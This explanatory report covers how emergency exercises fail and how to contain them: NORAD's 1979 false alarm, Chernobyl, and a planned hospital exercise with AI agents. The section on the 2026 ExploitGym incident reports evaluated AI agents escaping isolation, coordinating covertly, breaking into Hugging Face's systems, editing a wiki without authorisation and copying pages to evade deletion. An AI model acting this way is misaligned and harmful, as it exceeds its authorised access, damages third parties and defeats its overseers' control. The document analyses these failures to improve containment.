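| Grade | Meaning | Deadline |
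|---|---|---|
| Level 1 finding | Bad enough to cast doubt on whether officials could protect the public | Normally 120 days, with another demonstration |
| Level 2 finding | A failure that would not endanger the public by itself | The next exercise, usually two years later |

If a county sounds its sirens so late that residents could not leave in time, that could be a Level 1 finding, and the county would have to show within months that it had fixed the problem. A clerk's mistake on a contamination form would more likely be a Level 2 finding. Evaluators can also let players correct some mistakes on the spot.

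A satisfactory result supports FEMA's advice to the commission that there is "reasonable assurance" officials can protect the public. The reactor can then keep operating. If the commission decides that this assurance is missing and nobody corrects the problem within four months, it must consider whether to shut the reactor down.

This arrangement deals well with the failure that was common in Britain. Each problem has an owner and a deadline, and a company with a billion-dollar reactor has a strong interest in helping a poor county buy new sirens. The twelve actions from Alice probably would not have stayed unassigned for four years if a power station's licence had depended on them.

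It does less to prevent missed problems, and may make them more likely. Everyone involved wants a pass, and players who face similar exercises every two years learn what to expect. Scenarios used to end so reliably in a large release of radiation that players could predict it. In 2011 the commission changed its rules to require more variety, including attacks on the plant and accidents with little or no release.

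The exercises also leave out the residents, so when officials order an imaginary evacuation, nobody learns whether parents would drive to the school first and block the road. "Reasonable assurance" is a legal judgement rather than a probability, and no accident at an American commercial reactor since 1979 has forced an evacuation that could confirm it. The grades may predict real performance very well, or they may be as misleading as the stress test Dexia passed months before it needed a rescue in 2011.

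The six hospitals could adopt the same penalty. A hospital whose pharmacists miss too many bad orders in an exercise would have 120 days to pass a repeat test, or its agent would lose the power to place orders. Someone outside the six should choose the next fault, so that the hospitals don't prepare only for the misread stock figure they already know about. Hallett similarly recommends that outside experts challenge the plan for each pandemic exercise and ask the "what if" questions that nobody asked after Alice and Cygnus.

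## When an exercise affects real systems

American nuclear exercises leave out residents because a real evacuation order would put thousands of people on crowded roads, where some could die in accidents. Officials would learn more from a real evacuation, however. Every exercise involves some version of this trade-off, since any real component can reveal problems that a script would miss but can also do real damage.

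In the hospital exercise, for example, pharmacists will probably behave more naturally at their usual screens than in a meeting room. But if a simulated order for 810 vials reaches the real supplier, the supplier's agents may start rationing real antibiotics, and the exercise will cause the shortage that its organisers wanted to study.

### The false missile attack of November 1979

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, watches for missile attacks from a complex inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. In November 1979 it planned to test new warning software by simulating a third world war. According to the U.S. Space Force, the plan was to run the test on an off-line backup system.

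On 9 November the simulated attack appeared instead on the live warning displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The scenario's realism made the mistake worse. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that operators had seen false warnings before, but this one had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles.

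The best account of what exposed the error is Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter, which Odom (1979), a White House aide, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the data conflicted. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars were working normally and detected none. The warning satellites were also working and showed no launches.

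The officers could make this comparison because some of their data did not pass through NORAD's computers. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report on later false alarms, explains that satellites and some radars sent their data directly to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD. Officers could use the direct feed to check NORAD's warnings, just as a pharmacist could count the vials on the shelf to check the recorded stock.

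Brown wrote that officials judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to give its own all-clear. Either way, the check took a good part of the time available, since a land-based Soviet missile would arrive in about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one could arrive sooner.

### How far the response went

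Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of emergency conference. Duty officers routinely held conferences at the lowest level, and 78 of those in 1979 concerned possible threats to North America. The second level brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to help the forces survive an attack. The third would have included the president. The false alarm reached the second level, which officials used only four times in 1979 and the first half of 1980.

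Ten fighters took off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. No nuclear-armed aircraft took part. The Archive also links the incident to a night-time call in which an aide told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was reportedly a minute from phoning Carter when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The account of the calls is second-hand, from a colleague's memoir, so it deserves less weight than the official records.

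Brown told Carter that the incident was "completely contained within the command and control community." Whether he was right depends on what counts as contained, and nobody had set a limit in advance. The failure stayed bounded if the limit was that no nuclear forces should move, but not if it was that no aircraft should take off or that Moscow should have no cause for alarm. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter five days after the incident to complain of a "tremendous danger."

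Brown also found the outcome considerably reassuring about the whole warning system. The direct feeds and the officers did work well, but this was one result from a fairly quiet day. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in criticism that the National Security Archive summarises, points out that the same false alarm could have gone worse during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment.

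### A second alert caused by looking for the first

NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that after four months of tests, investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. They never established the newspapers' account, which blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape.

As an immediate remedy, Brown forbade staff to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. He told Carter this had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence, but people could still forget or break the rule. NORAD later built a separate test facility outside the mountain, which GAO expected to prevent such errors (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981). The separate facility is the better safeguard because it has no connection through which test data could reach the main system.

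Neither measure dealt with a weakness in how NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts. It constantly sent them test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines.

Three days later, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault reappeared, the false warnings went out again, and the crews started their engines a second time. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD then changed the format of its line checks so that they contained no missile numbers. It also installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to others.

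### The safety test at Chernobyl

NORAD intended to keep its simulation apart from the live system, whereas staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine ran a test on a working reactor in April 1986. They wanted to know whether a turbine that had lost its steam could, as it slowed down, power the cooling pumps until diesel generators took over.

Electricity grid controllers asked for a delay of several hours, so a night shift with little preparation carried out the test. The reactor's power fell far below the planned level, to a range where this design was unstable. The operators continued anyway, with some safety systems switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods caused a power surge, and the reactor exploded.

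The planned power level could have served as a stopping rule, but nobody stopped the exercise when the reactor's power fell below it. By the time someone tried to shut the reactor down, the shutdown mechanism was dangerous to use.

### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

In 2026, models in several AI evaluations reached real organisations. The largest known case happened during ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models ran with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

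METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which should have worked separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

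OpenAI's technical report makes it possible to follow what the people did.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the evaluation, and the on-call team advises that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an internal service crashes, staff find that agents have taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
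| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's working systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents' role, and it stops the evaluations |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise its own agents. The alert of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI, because its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

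Hugging Face was quicker to detect the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the detection to the same week as the announcement. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company's monitoring uses a language model to separate important signals from routine activity.

### Other organisations that agents reached

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April.

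OpenAI's agents had also been writing on a nearly abandoned German programming wiki since May, although OpenAI had intended them only to read the internet. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports that they made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 invented names. When a moderator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Investigators could not tell whether these agents were in training or under evaluation.

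### Which barriers held

Unlike the experiments with live agents, the Hugging Face case involved actions by people, AI agents and institutions, and nobody was pretending. It can therefore serve as an unplanned observation of a mixed system, although no one had stated a limit for the harm.

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet and from other agents | Failed |
| Safeguards on the models | OpenAI had deliberately reduced them for the test |
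| On-call staff on 27 June | Saw suspicious activity and let the run continue |
| Repairs of 5 and 6 July | Agents were back on the internet within two days |
| The agents' own restraint | A few refused, but none alerted a person |
| Hugging Face's monitoring | Detected the intrusion after it had begun |
| OpenAI's shutdown of the models | Worked late, and missed one version until 29 July |

OpenAI reduced the safeguards because it wanted to know what its models could do at their worst, and testing a model that refuses to attack anything wouldn't reveal this. But reducing them also made an escape more dangerous. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and software for customers could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

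The 27 June decision was probably the most important human error, because it came two weeks before the break-in. But a pause that day would have helped only if staff had then understood the problem. They took the affected service offline on 5 July, but OpenAI says its incident leaders still did not understand why the message board mattered, and the evaluations resumed two days later.

The agents obtained administrator-level access, ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. The agents' purpose seems to have limited the harm at least as much as the defences did. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, while Hugging Face thought they were trying to steal the answers. Neither purpose gave them much reason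 to destroy anything.

It is also unclear what ended the attack. Hugging Face responded, but many of the agents' runs also ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. If the runs ended because they reached a time limit, a longer evaluation might have done more damage.

METR had good access by the standards of such investigations, with more than a thousand complete records of agents' reasoning and actions. But its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the material, and let OpenAI remove non-public details. OpenAI's response was outside their remit, so most of what is publicly known about OpenAI's decision of 27 June comes from OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws a blunter conclusion from the company's report, that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

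### Agents as a crowd in a disaster

Simon, who works in Microsoft's security division, spent years studying how people communicate in emergencies, a field called crisis informatics. In September 2026 he proposed using that research to interpret the wiki and Hugging Face incidents. When disasters cut off people's usual channels, they gather on whatever channel still works, form groups, invent conventions and often help strangers at some personal sacrifice.

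He finds parallels to most of this among the agents. They gathered on a shared surface and agreed on signals such as HOLD and STOP. One agent came to direct hundreds of others. Some risked ending their own runs by doing experiments to inform the rest.

Simon's most useful point is that a group can do any one of three things without the others: coordinate well, hold true beliefs and stay within its authority. The agents coordinated well enough to do things none could do alone, but they acted without authorisation and on the false belief that the scorer would read their records to check for cheating. Some adopted digital signatures, which let them check who had sent a message but not whether it was true.

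If the six hospitals' agents learn to share stock figures smoothly during an exercise, evaluators should still check whether the figures are right and whether anyone allowed the agents to share them.

The comparison with human crowds is less well supported. Simon looked for behaviour that matched known concepts, and such a search will usually find some. His two cases are not independent because they involve related models from one company, and he relied on published accounts that OpenAI had partly shaped. The agents also never had a communication channel to lose, unlike people in a disaster. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that training agents to work in teams taught them to look for partners even when nobody had provided a way to reach them.

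Simon accepts most of these limits and says his reading does not depend on where the behaviour came from. He also cites his own exercise to show that shared channels can improve performance. Rescuers with social media found 95.45% of the simulated casualties, and those without it found 86.36%. Those figures would fit 21 and 19 casualties out of 22, so the difference could be two casualties.

His suggestion that agents organise in earnest when they share a pressing task is more promising because it can be tested. Evidence from ExploitGym gives it some support. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Organisers could give some groups of isolated agents an impossible task and other groups a merely difficult one, then count how many agents in each group look for a way to contact the others.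 They should run this test under very strong containment.

### Marking what is simulated

Simulated information needs a label that stays attached when the information is copied. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical military exercise that includes an invented missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third recommends a response. If the word "exercise" is dropped along the way, an officer sees three documents that agree, though all three come from one fictional event.

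A written label is therefore too weak. An AI agent that reads it will also know it is in a test, which may change its behaviour. The hospitals could solve both problems by marking the real orders instead. If the real supplier accepts only orders with a digital signature that the exercise software can't produce, it will reject any simulated order that reaches it, even one that has lost its label. The agents don't need to see which orders are signed.

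### Credentials and separation

Every agent should have its own passwords and access keys, which work only for the exercise and expire at a stated time. OpenAI's agents had shared a credential, which the company removed from new research work after the July crash. Expiry limits how long an agent can misuse its access, but it may not reduce the harm much. In the Hugging Face attack, agents went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several systems in under 13 hours, so a key that lasts for the whole ten-day hospital exercise would be valid for far too long.

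The agents also used other people's passwords they had found exposed on the internet. The organisers can't make these passwords expire, so they need to keep the exercise off any network that leads to real systems, including the services that supply its software and store its files. OpenAI now plans at least two independent layers of network isolation for its riskiest work, so that agents that get past one layer still face another.

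Before the first run, the organisers should try to break the separation between the exercise and real systems, using fault injection as engineers do with other systems. They can remove a label, replay yesterday's briefing and send a simulated order to the real supplier. If the order arrives, they have found a gap after only one harmless message got through.

### Someone who can stop the run

The hospital design lets anyone halt the exercise if it affects a real system or a real patient. It also needs one named person on each shift who must decide whether to halt it, because when anyone can stop the exercise, everyone may assume that someone else will. That person should not be responsible for finishing the exercise on time.

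On 27 June, the on-call staff had an alert, an explanation for it and a run they could have stopped. OpenAI has since changed the default, so staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also building tools to end a run if nobody answers an alert, and is deciding in advance who may approve a restart. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but staff had an alert two weeks before the break-in, so the pause rule is probably more important.

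The organisers should also test the stop procedure before they need it, by halting a full practice run and checking that every agent, copy and scheduled task has ended. They should consider whether the halt itself could do harm, for example by leaving a pharmacist's real orders stuck in a queue.

People outside the exercise also need a telephone number, so that if the supplier's security staff see strange orders, they can ask whether an exercise is under way and reach the person who can end it. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, but neither yet knew that OpenAI's evaluation was the cause.

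These precautions make an exercise less realistic, since a sealed copy of the supplier's system can't show how the supplier's security staff would react to a real intrusion. The hospitals can recover some of that realism by inviting those staff to defend the copy with their usual tools, without telling them which day the trouble will start.

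## What a simulation can and cannot prove about containment

Suppose the hospitals run their exercise four times on the sealed copy, under the same conditions. Each time, only one hospital runs out of the antibiotic, and it restocks within 48 hours. The health authority would like to announce that a misread stock figure can no longer cause a regional shortage.

*How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (Parson, 1996) mentions a US Air Force war game whose director concluded from it that the United States could use nuclear weapons on selected military targets, and force concessions from the Soviet Union, without starting a general nuclear war. This was a risky conclusion to draw from a game, and nobody could safely have checked whether the conflict would stay contained.

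The hospitals' four runs support the announcement only if five premises are true.

1. The simulation contains the routes by which the failure could spread.
2. The people and AI agents behave as they would in a real shortage.
3. The injects cover the conditions that matter.
4. The measurements capture the harm that the hospitals want to limit.
5. The organisers played enough runs to rule out luck.

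If one premise is false, a real failure might still stay bounded, but the four runs would no longer be a good reason to think so.

### Missing routes

Planners can include only the routes they know about and are willing to discuss. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) warn against the "sanitary fantasy", a game in which nothing goes wrong and nobody misbehaves. Their main example is American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which damaged the country's reputation in the Arab world. Few designers of a game about the Iraq war would have thought of it, or wanted to. Similarly, a ward manager at one of the hospitals might hide vials for her own patients, and that hospital's planners might prefer not to mention the possibility.

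Some omissions are oversights. Jackson and McKay cite a study of hospital exercises, most of which left out children, even though children have needs of their own in an emergency.

The organisers can reply that they don't have to list every route. If they copy the real ordering software, they also copy connections that nobody has noticed. Locked cabinets with no software control also protect against ordering errors nobody imagined, although a ward manager with a key can still open them.

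### Players who know it is an exercise

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006), who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, writes that players tend to take more risks than they would in reality because no real lives are at stake, no subordinates protest, and nothing happens after the last move. In Cold War games, players on the American side often lost groups of amphibious ships they had left exposed.

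A fixed end date could badly distort the hospital exercise. A real official hesitates to release the reserve because an epidemic might come next month. If the exercise ends on day ten, the simulated official has no next month to worry about and may release the vials sooner, which makes the shortage look easier to contain than it is.

Simulated decisions that come unrealistically fast can mislead professionals too. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, a few experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly. This let commanders strike first, and they won a crushing victory. The assessment praised fast, networked command. Rubel, who watched the game, thinks the unrealistic leadership made that assessment invalid. A stand-in that releases the hospitals' reserve without delay can lead to the same error.

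Defenders of games answer that players need to behave realistically only where it affects the result. Perla and McGrady argue that a good game is closer to real experience than a book or film, because players have to act and take responsibility for what follows. Their psychological evidence is thin. In one experiment they cite, students who read an account that made George Washington's election sound uncertain took longer to confirm that he was the first president. Perla and McGrady admit that this doesn't prove much, and the experiment tested readers rather than players.

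The organisers can keep the end date secret and warn the official that a second emergency may follow. They can also themselves place the worst orders the agents are permitted to place, in case an agent recognises the test.

### Conditions nobody tried

The hospital design has three possible failures, which gives eight combinations to test. Twenty possible failures would give more than a million, so a real crisis will probably involve a combination that the organisers never tested.

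They may not need to play every condition, because success under a demanding condition often implies success under milder ones. If the reserve is enough for slow coordination and manual ordering together, it should be enough for slow coordination alone.

This reasoning is sound for capacity but can fail for detection, because people notice a severe fault more easily than a small one. A pharmacist who would stop an order for 810 vials might approve one for 130, and 25 such errors could use up the supplier's stock before anyone investigates. The organisers should therefore test small faults as well as large ones.

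### Four ways of relaxing realism

Every exercise departs from reality in some way. Jackson and McKay could not find a systematic account of what organisers lose with each departure, so they examined four departures themselves.

| Departure from reality | What organisers can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Players talk instead of deploying anything | Whether the plan has large gaps | Whether failures occur that need real vehicles, equipment or confused news |
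| The emergency overloads the system | Which parts break first, including ones nobody suspected | Whether the same parts would break in a smaller emergency |
| The organisers force a failure | What the failure leads to, and whether players can work around it | How often the failure occurs |
| One function runs in isolation | How that function performs in detail | Whether failures arrive from other functions or pass on to them |

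Jackson and McKay warn against drawing conclusions about failures that an exercise's design excluded. For example, organisers who run an exercise in a meeting room cannot learn from it whether their lorries would break down.

Overload is assessed by comparing the emergency with the system's planned capacity. If the hospitals' reserve can serve 1,000 patients a day, results from an exercise with 3,000 patients a day need special interpretation, but results from one with 900 do not.

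The hospital exercise relies on a forced failure, because the organisers change the stock figure. The four runs therefore provide evidence about what happens after a figure is misread, but not about how often that happens. That frequency could greatly affect the risk of a regional shortage. If 1% of such errors exceed the limit and the region has 50 errors a year, the chance of at least one regional shortage that year is about 40%.

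Organisers of an isolated drill can simulate some of the missing links, for example by having people phone the pharmacist as worried ward staff. But they still have to work out separately how a mistake in the pharmacy would affect the supplier.

### Measuring the wrong harm

The hospitals' limit counts places without the antibiotic, so a run could stay within it while doctors postpone operations to save vials, or while the supplier protects the six hospitals by cutting deliveries to a seventh outside the region. Any measure will miss some harm, but the organisers can reduce the problem by choosing the main measure before the first run, counting untreated patients as well, and tracking deliveries to at least one customer outside the exercise.

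The measurement also means little if an umpire decides the result. In games that Rubel calls "freely assessed", umpires sometimes start with the situation the sponsor wants next and work backwards to its cause. Rubel thinks such games can reveal defects in a plan but can't show who would win. They also can't show whether a failure would stay bounded, because an umpire who wants players to discuss two empty hospitals can decide that a second one has emptied.

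### How many runs are enough

Suppose the first four premises are true and the runs are independent repeats of one test. A breach is a run in which the failure exceeds the limit. If a fraction p of all runs would be breaches, the chance that n runs include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no breach occurs in n runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the breach rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

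| Independent runs, none with a breach | 95% upper limit on the breach rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |

After four clean runs, the organisers can't rule out a breach rate of 50%. The real rate may be zero, but a system that fails half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of producing four clean runs in a row.

RAND played its Robot Insurgency scenario four times, so four is a realistic number of runs, although those games were not meant to test containment. Smith and colleagues say they will look for trends and judge which policies are best only when they have enough runs of a single scenario. One of RAND's collections contains 26 games, but they cover five scenarios, so the 11% limit would not apply to them either.

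The hospitals would have the same problem if each of their four runs used a different combination of failures, because each combination would have one clean run and an upper limit of 95%. Playing 300 ten-day runs with real staff, one after another, would take more than eight years.

### Runs that resemble one another

Software can play 300 runs much faster, but the runs may not be independent. Suppose the organisers write ten scenarios and play each one 30 times, changing only the randomness in the language models' outputs. Two runs of the same scenario are likely to end alike. A correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always have the same result.

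When runs of the same scenario are correlated, a standard rule estimates the number of independent runs by dividing the total by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With 30 runs of each of ten scenarios and a ρ of 0.2, the 300 runs count as about 44 independent ones (300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.2)), and the upper limit rises from 1% to 6.6%. If ρ were 1, they would count as ten and the limit would be 26%.

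An example shows why the loss is so large. If 26% of all possible scenarios are vulnerable, and a quarter of the runs in a vulnerable scenario end in a breach, the overall breach rate is 6.5%. Organisers who pick ten scenarios at random have about a 5% chance of picking no vulnerable ones, in which case even 30,000 runs of those ten would produce no breach. If they instead played 300 independently chosen scenarios once each, the limit would return to 1%.

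The rule is approximate, and in some cases with the same correlation the true limit would be lower. A bigger problem is that a perfect record gives no information about the correlation, because every run has the same result. The organisers would have to estimate it from something that varies, such as the lowest stock level in each run. They also choose their scenarios deliberately, so the ten are not a random sample of possible emergencies.

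Running a simulation more times can't test a route that it omits. If the simulated hospitals can't telephone one another, a rumour of a shortage can't spread between them in any run. The 1% limit describes breaches inside the simulation, and it applies to real hospitals only as far as the other premises hold.

### One breach against many successes

A breach is therefore more informative than a clean run. If the hospitals claim that a misread figure never empties a second hospital under the tested conditions, a single genuine breach refutes the claim, even after 299 clean runs. A record with no breaches supports the claim only for those conditions and does not completely prove it.

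A claim about a rate is harder to refute. Suppose the hospitals say that fewer than 2% of such errors exceed the limit. One breach in 300 independent runs is consistent with this, since the upper confidence limit on the breach rate is about 1.6%. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of at least one breach in four runs would be about 8%, so a breach in the first four should worry the organisers and prompt more runs.

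A breach may also result from a defect in the simulation. The Dark Winter exercise of June 2001 simulated a smallpox attack, and its designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. Perla and McGrady consider this rate too high and say it made the epidemic virtually unstoppable. At ten infections per patient, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 at three per patient.

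Nunn told Congress that the exercise had convinced him the country was unprepared. He may have been right, but the players' failure to contain the epidemic was weak evidence of that, because the result depended so heavily on a number the designers had chosen. According to Perla and McGrady, later exercises applied some of the same assumptions to other biological agents.

The Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942 shows how hard it can be to tell an artefact from a warning. During the game, a roll of the dice let American bombers sink a Japanese carrier, and the umpires put it back into play. Parson cites an account that describes the navy's games before the battle as rigged to mislead senior commanders. Rubel thinks the umpires were right to reject the roll, because bombers in level flight rarely hit ships and a lucky hit was not evidence about the plan.

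In the same rehearsal, someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet while it was attacking Midway. The planners seem to have ignored the question, since their plan depended on surprise and they had no time to write another. In the battle, American carriers did ambush the fleet, and Japan lost four carriers. Rubel takes these details from a book by a Japanese naval officer, so they may not be exact. They still show that the same people can correctly reject one bad result and wrongly ignore another.

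The best check is to correct the suspect part of the simulation and run it again. Dark Winter's designers could have repeated the exercise with each patient infecting three others to see whether the epidemic still escaped. The hospitals should check surprising successes in the same way, because a defect in a simulation can hide a breach as easily as it can create one.

Someone with no stake in the result should decide which findings are artefacts of the simulation, preferably by rules written before the first run. Rubel reports that players often object to the scenario to protect themselves in case they lose, and contractors who hope for more work have a reason not to press unwelcome findings on their client.

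### Evidence or only hypotheses

Even a well-run game may not count as evidence. Parson thinks games are useful for finding ideas but can't predict events or test hypotheses, because each one is a tiny sample of something very complicated. An exercise about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, for example, led a planner to realise that Teheran had ten times as much usable jet fuel as anyone had thought, but the evidence for this was the kerosene that households used for cooking. Games are also vivid, which makes people too confident in their lessons.

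Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, similarly describes gaming as "not a solution method" and its output as better understanding. A blog post, *Parson* (2007), summarises a chapter in which Parson also urges caution because researchers can't easily repeat a complex game under controlled conditions.

Supporters of experimental wargames try to meet that objection. According to the educational website PolicyEd, these games need enough players and repetitions to generalise beyond one game, and scenarios that don't build in the result. Lamparth and colleagues took this approach when they compared 48 expert teams with language models. PolicyEd also says that wargames don't predict what will happen and are mainly useful for explaining players' choices.

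Language models have made it easy to repeat a simulation, which weakens Parson's objection. But when models stand in for people, hundreds of controlled runs are still an experiment on models rather than people.

Rubel calls the knowledge from games "indicative", meaning that it points to possible causes and effects without proving them. He makes an exception for games about command and control, in which players actually send messages and give orders. He thinks organisers who repeat such a game can treat the messages and orders as experimental data, even though the battle is imaginary. He also describes a state emergency agency that learned during a game that it had to request federal help formally. One game was enough to learn this because it was a fact about the rules.

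Rubel's exception is probably the best guide for the hospitals, because it focuses on what happened in the exercise. The pharmacists read orders at their usual screens, so the share of errors they missed is evidence about pharmacists. Likewise, the supplier's agents divided the stock, so their allocations are evidence about those agents. Nobody fell ill, however, so the number of untreated patients had to be calculated by a model and is only as reliable as that model.

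By this test, a discussion provides evidence about opinions. Rubel does not count a discussion as a game if the only data are what participants said. He adopts Perla's definition, in which players' decisions affect later events. The Robot Insurgency exercise would not meet that definition because its second turn was fixed in advance. However, Perla and McGrady, writing five years after Rubel, count discussions around a table as games.

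Rubel also seems to disagree with Jackson and McKay about combining results. Jackson and McKay regard one exercise as essentially one observation, so they want organisations to pool exercises and real incidents and see which failures recur. Rubel objects to counting, and imagines two games in which several ships of the same new type sink. The first game tested the ships' defences, but in the second the umpires sank the ships to give commanders something to report. The repeated losses would suggest a weakness that the second game never tested.

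The two positions are compatible if analysts exclude failures that the organisers forced. Analysts should also check whether the same experts attended several games. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave more weight to frequent findings, although some may have recurred only because the same senior people kept repeating their opinions.

### Wording the hospitals' claim

After four clean runs, the health authority could make either of the statements below. Each column reads downwards as one statement.

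| Overstated | Supported by the exercise |
|---|---|
| The exercise proved that our hospitals are safe from stock errors. | In four runs, one misread stock figure left no more than one hospital without the antibiotic, for no more than 48 hours. |
| Our safeguards work whatever goes wrong. | The factories were working, the usual staff were on duty, and we used a sealed copy of the ordering system. |
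| A regional shortage cannot happen. | Even if the runs were realistic and independent, they cannot rule out a breach rate as high as 53%. |
| We tested the whole system. | We did not test a contaminated batch, an epidemic or errors at several hospitals at once. |
| No further exercises are necessary. | We will test again if the agents, the rationing rule or the staffing changes. |

The authority may find the second statement too weak to announce. It could justify a stronger one by installing the locked cabinets and promising only that no ordering error can empty them within two days. Engineers could check that promise by confirming that no software controls the cabinets and that each holds enough to supply a ward for two days in a bad week.
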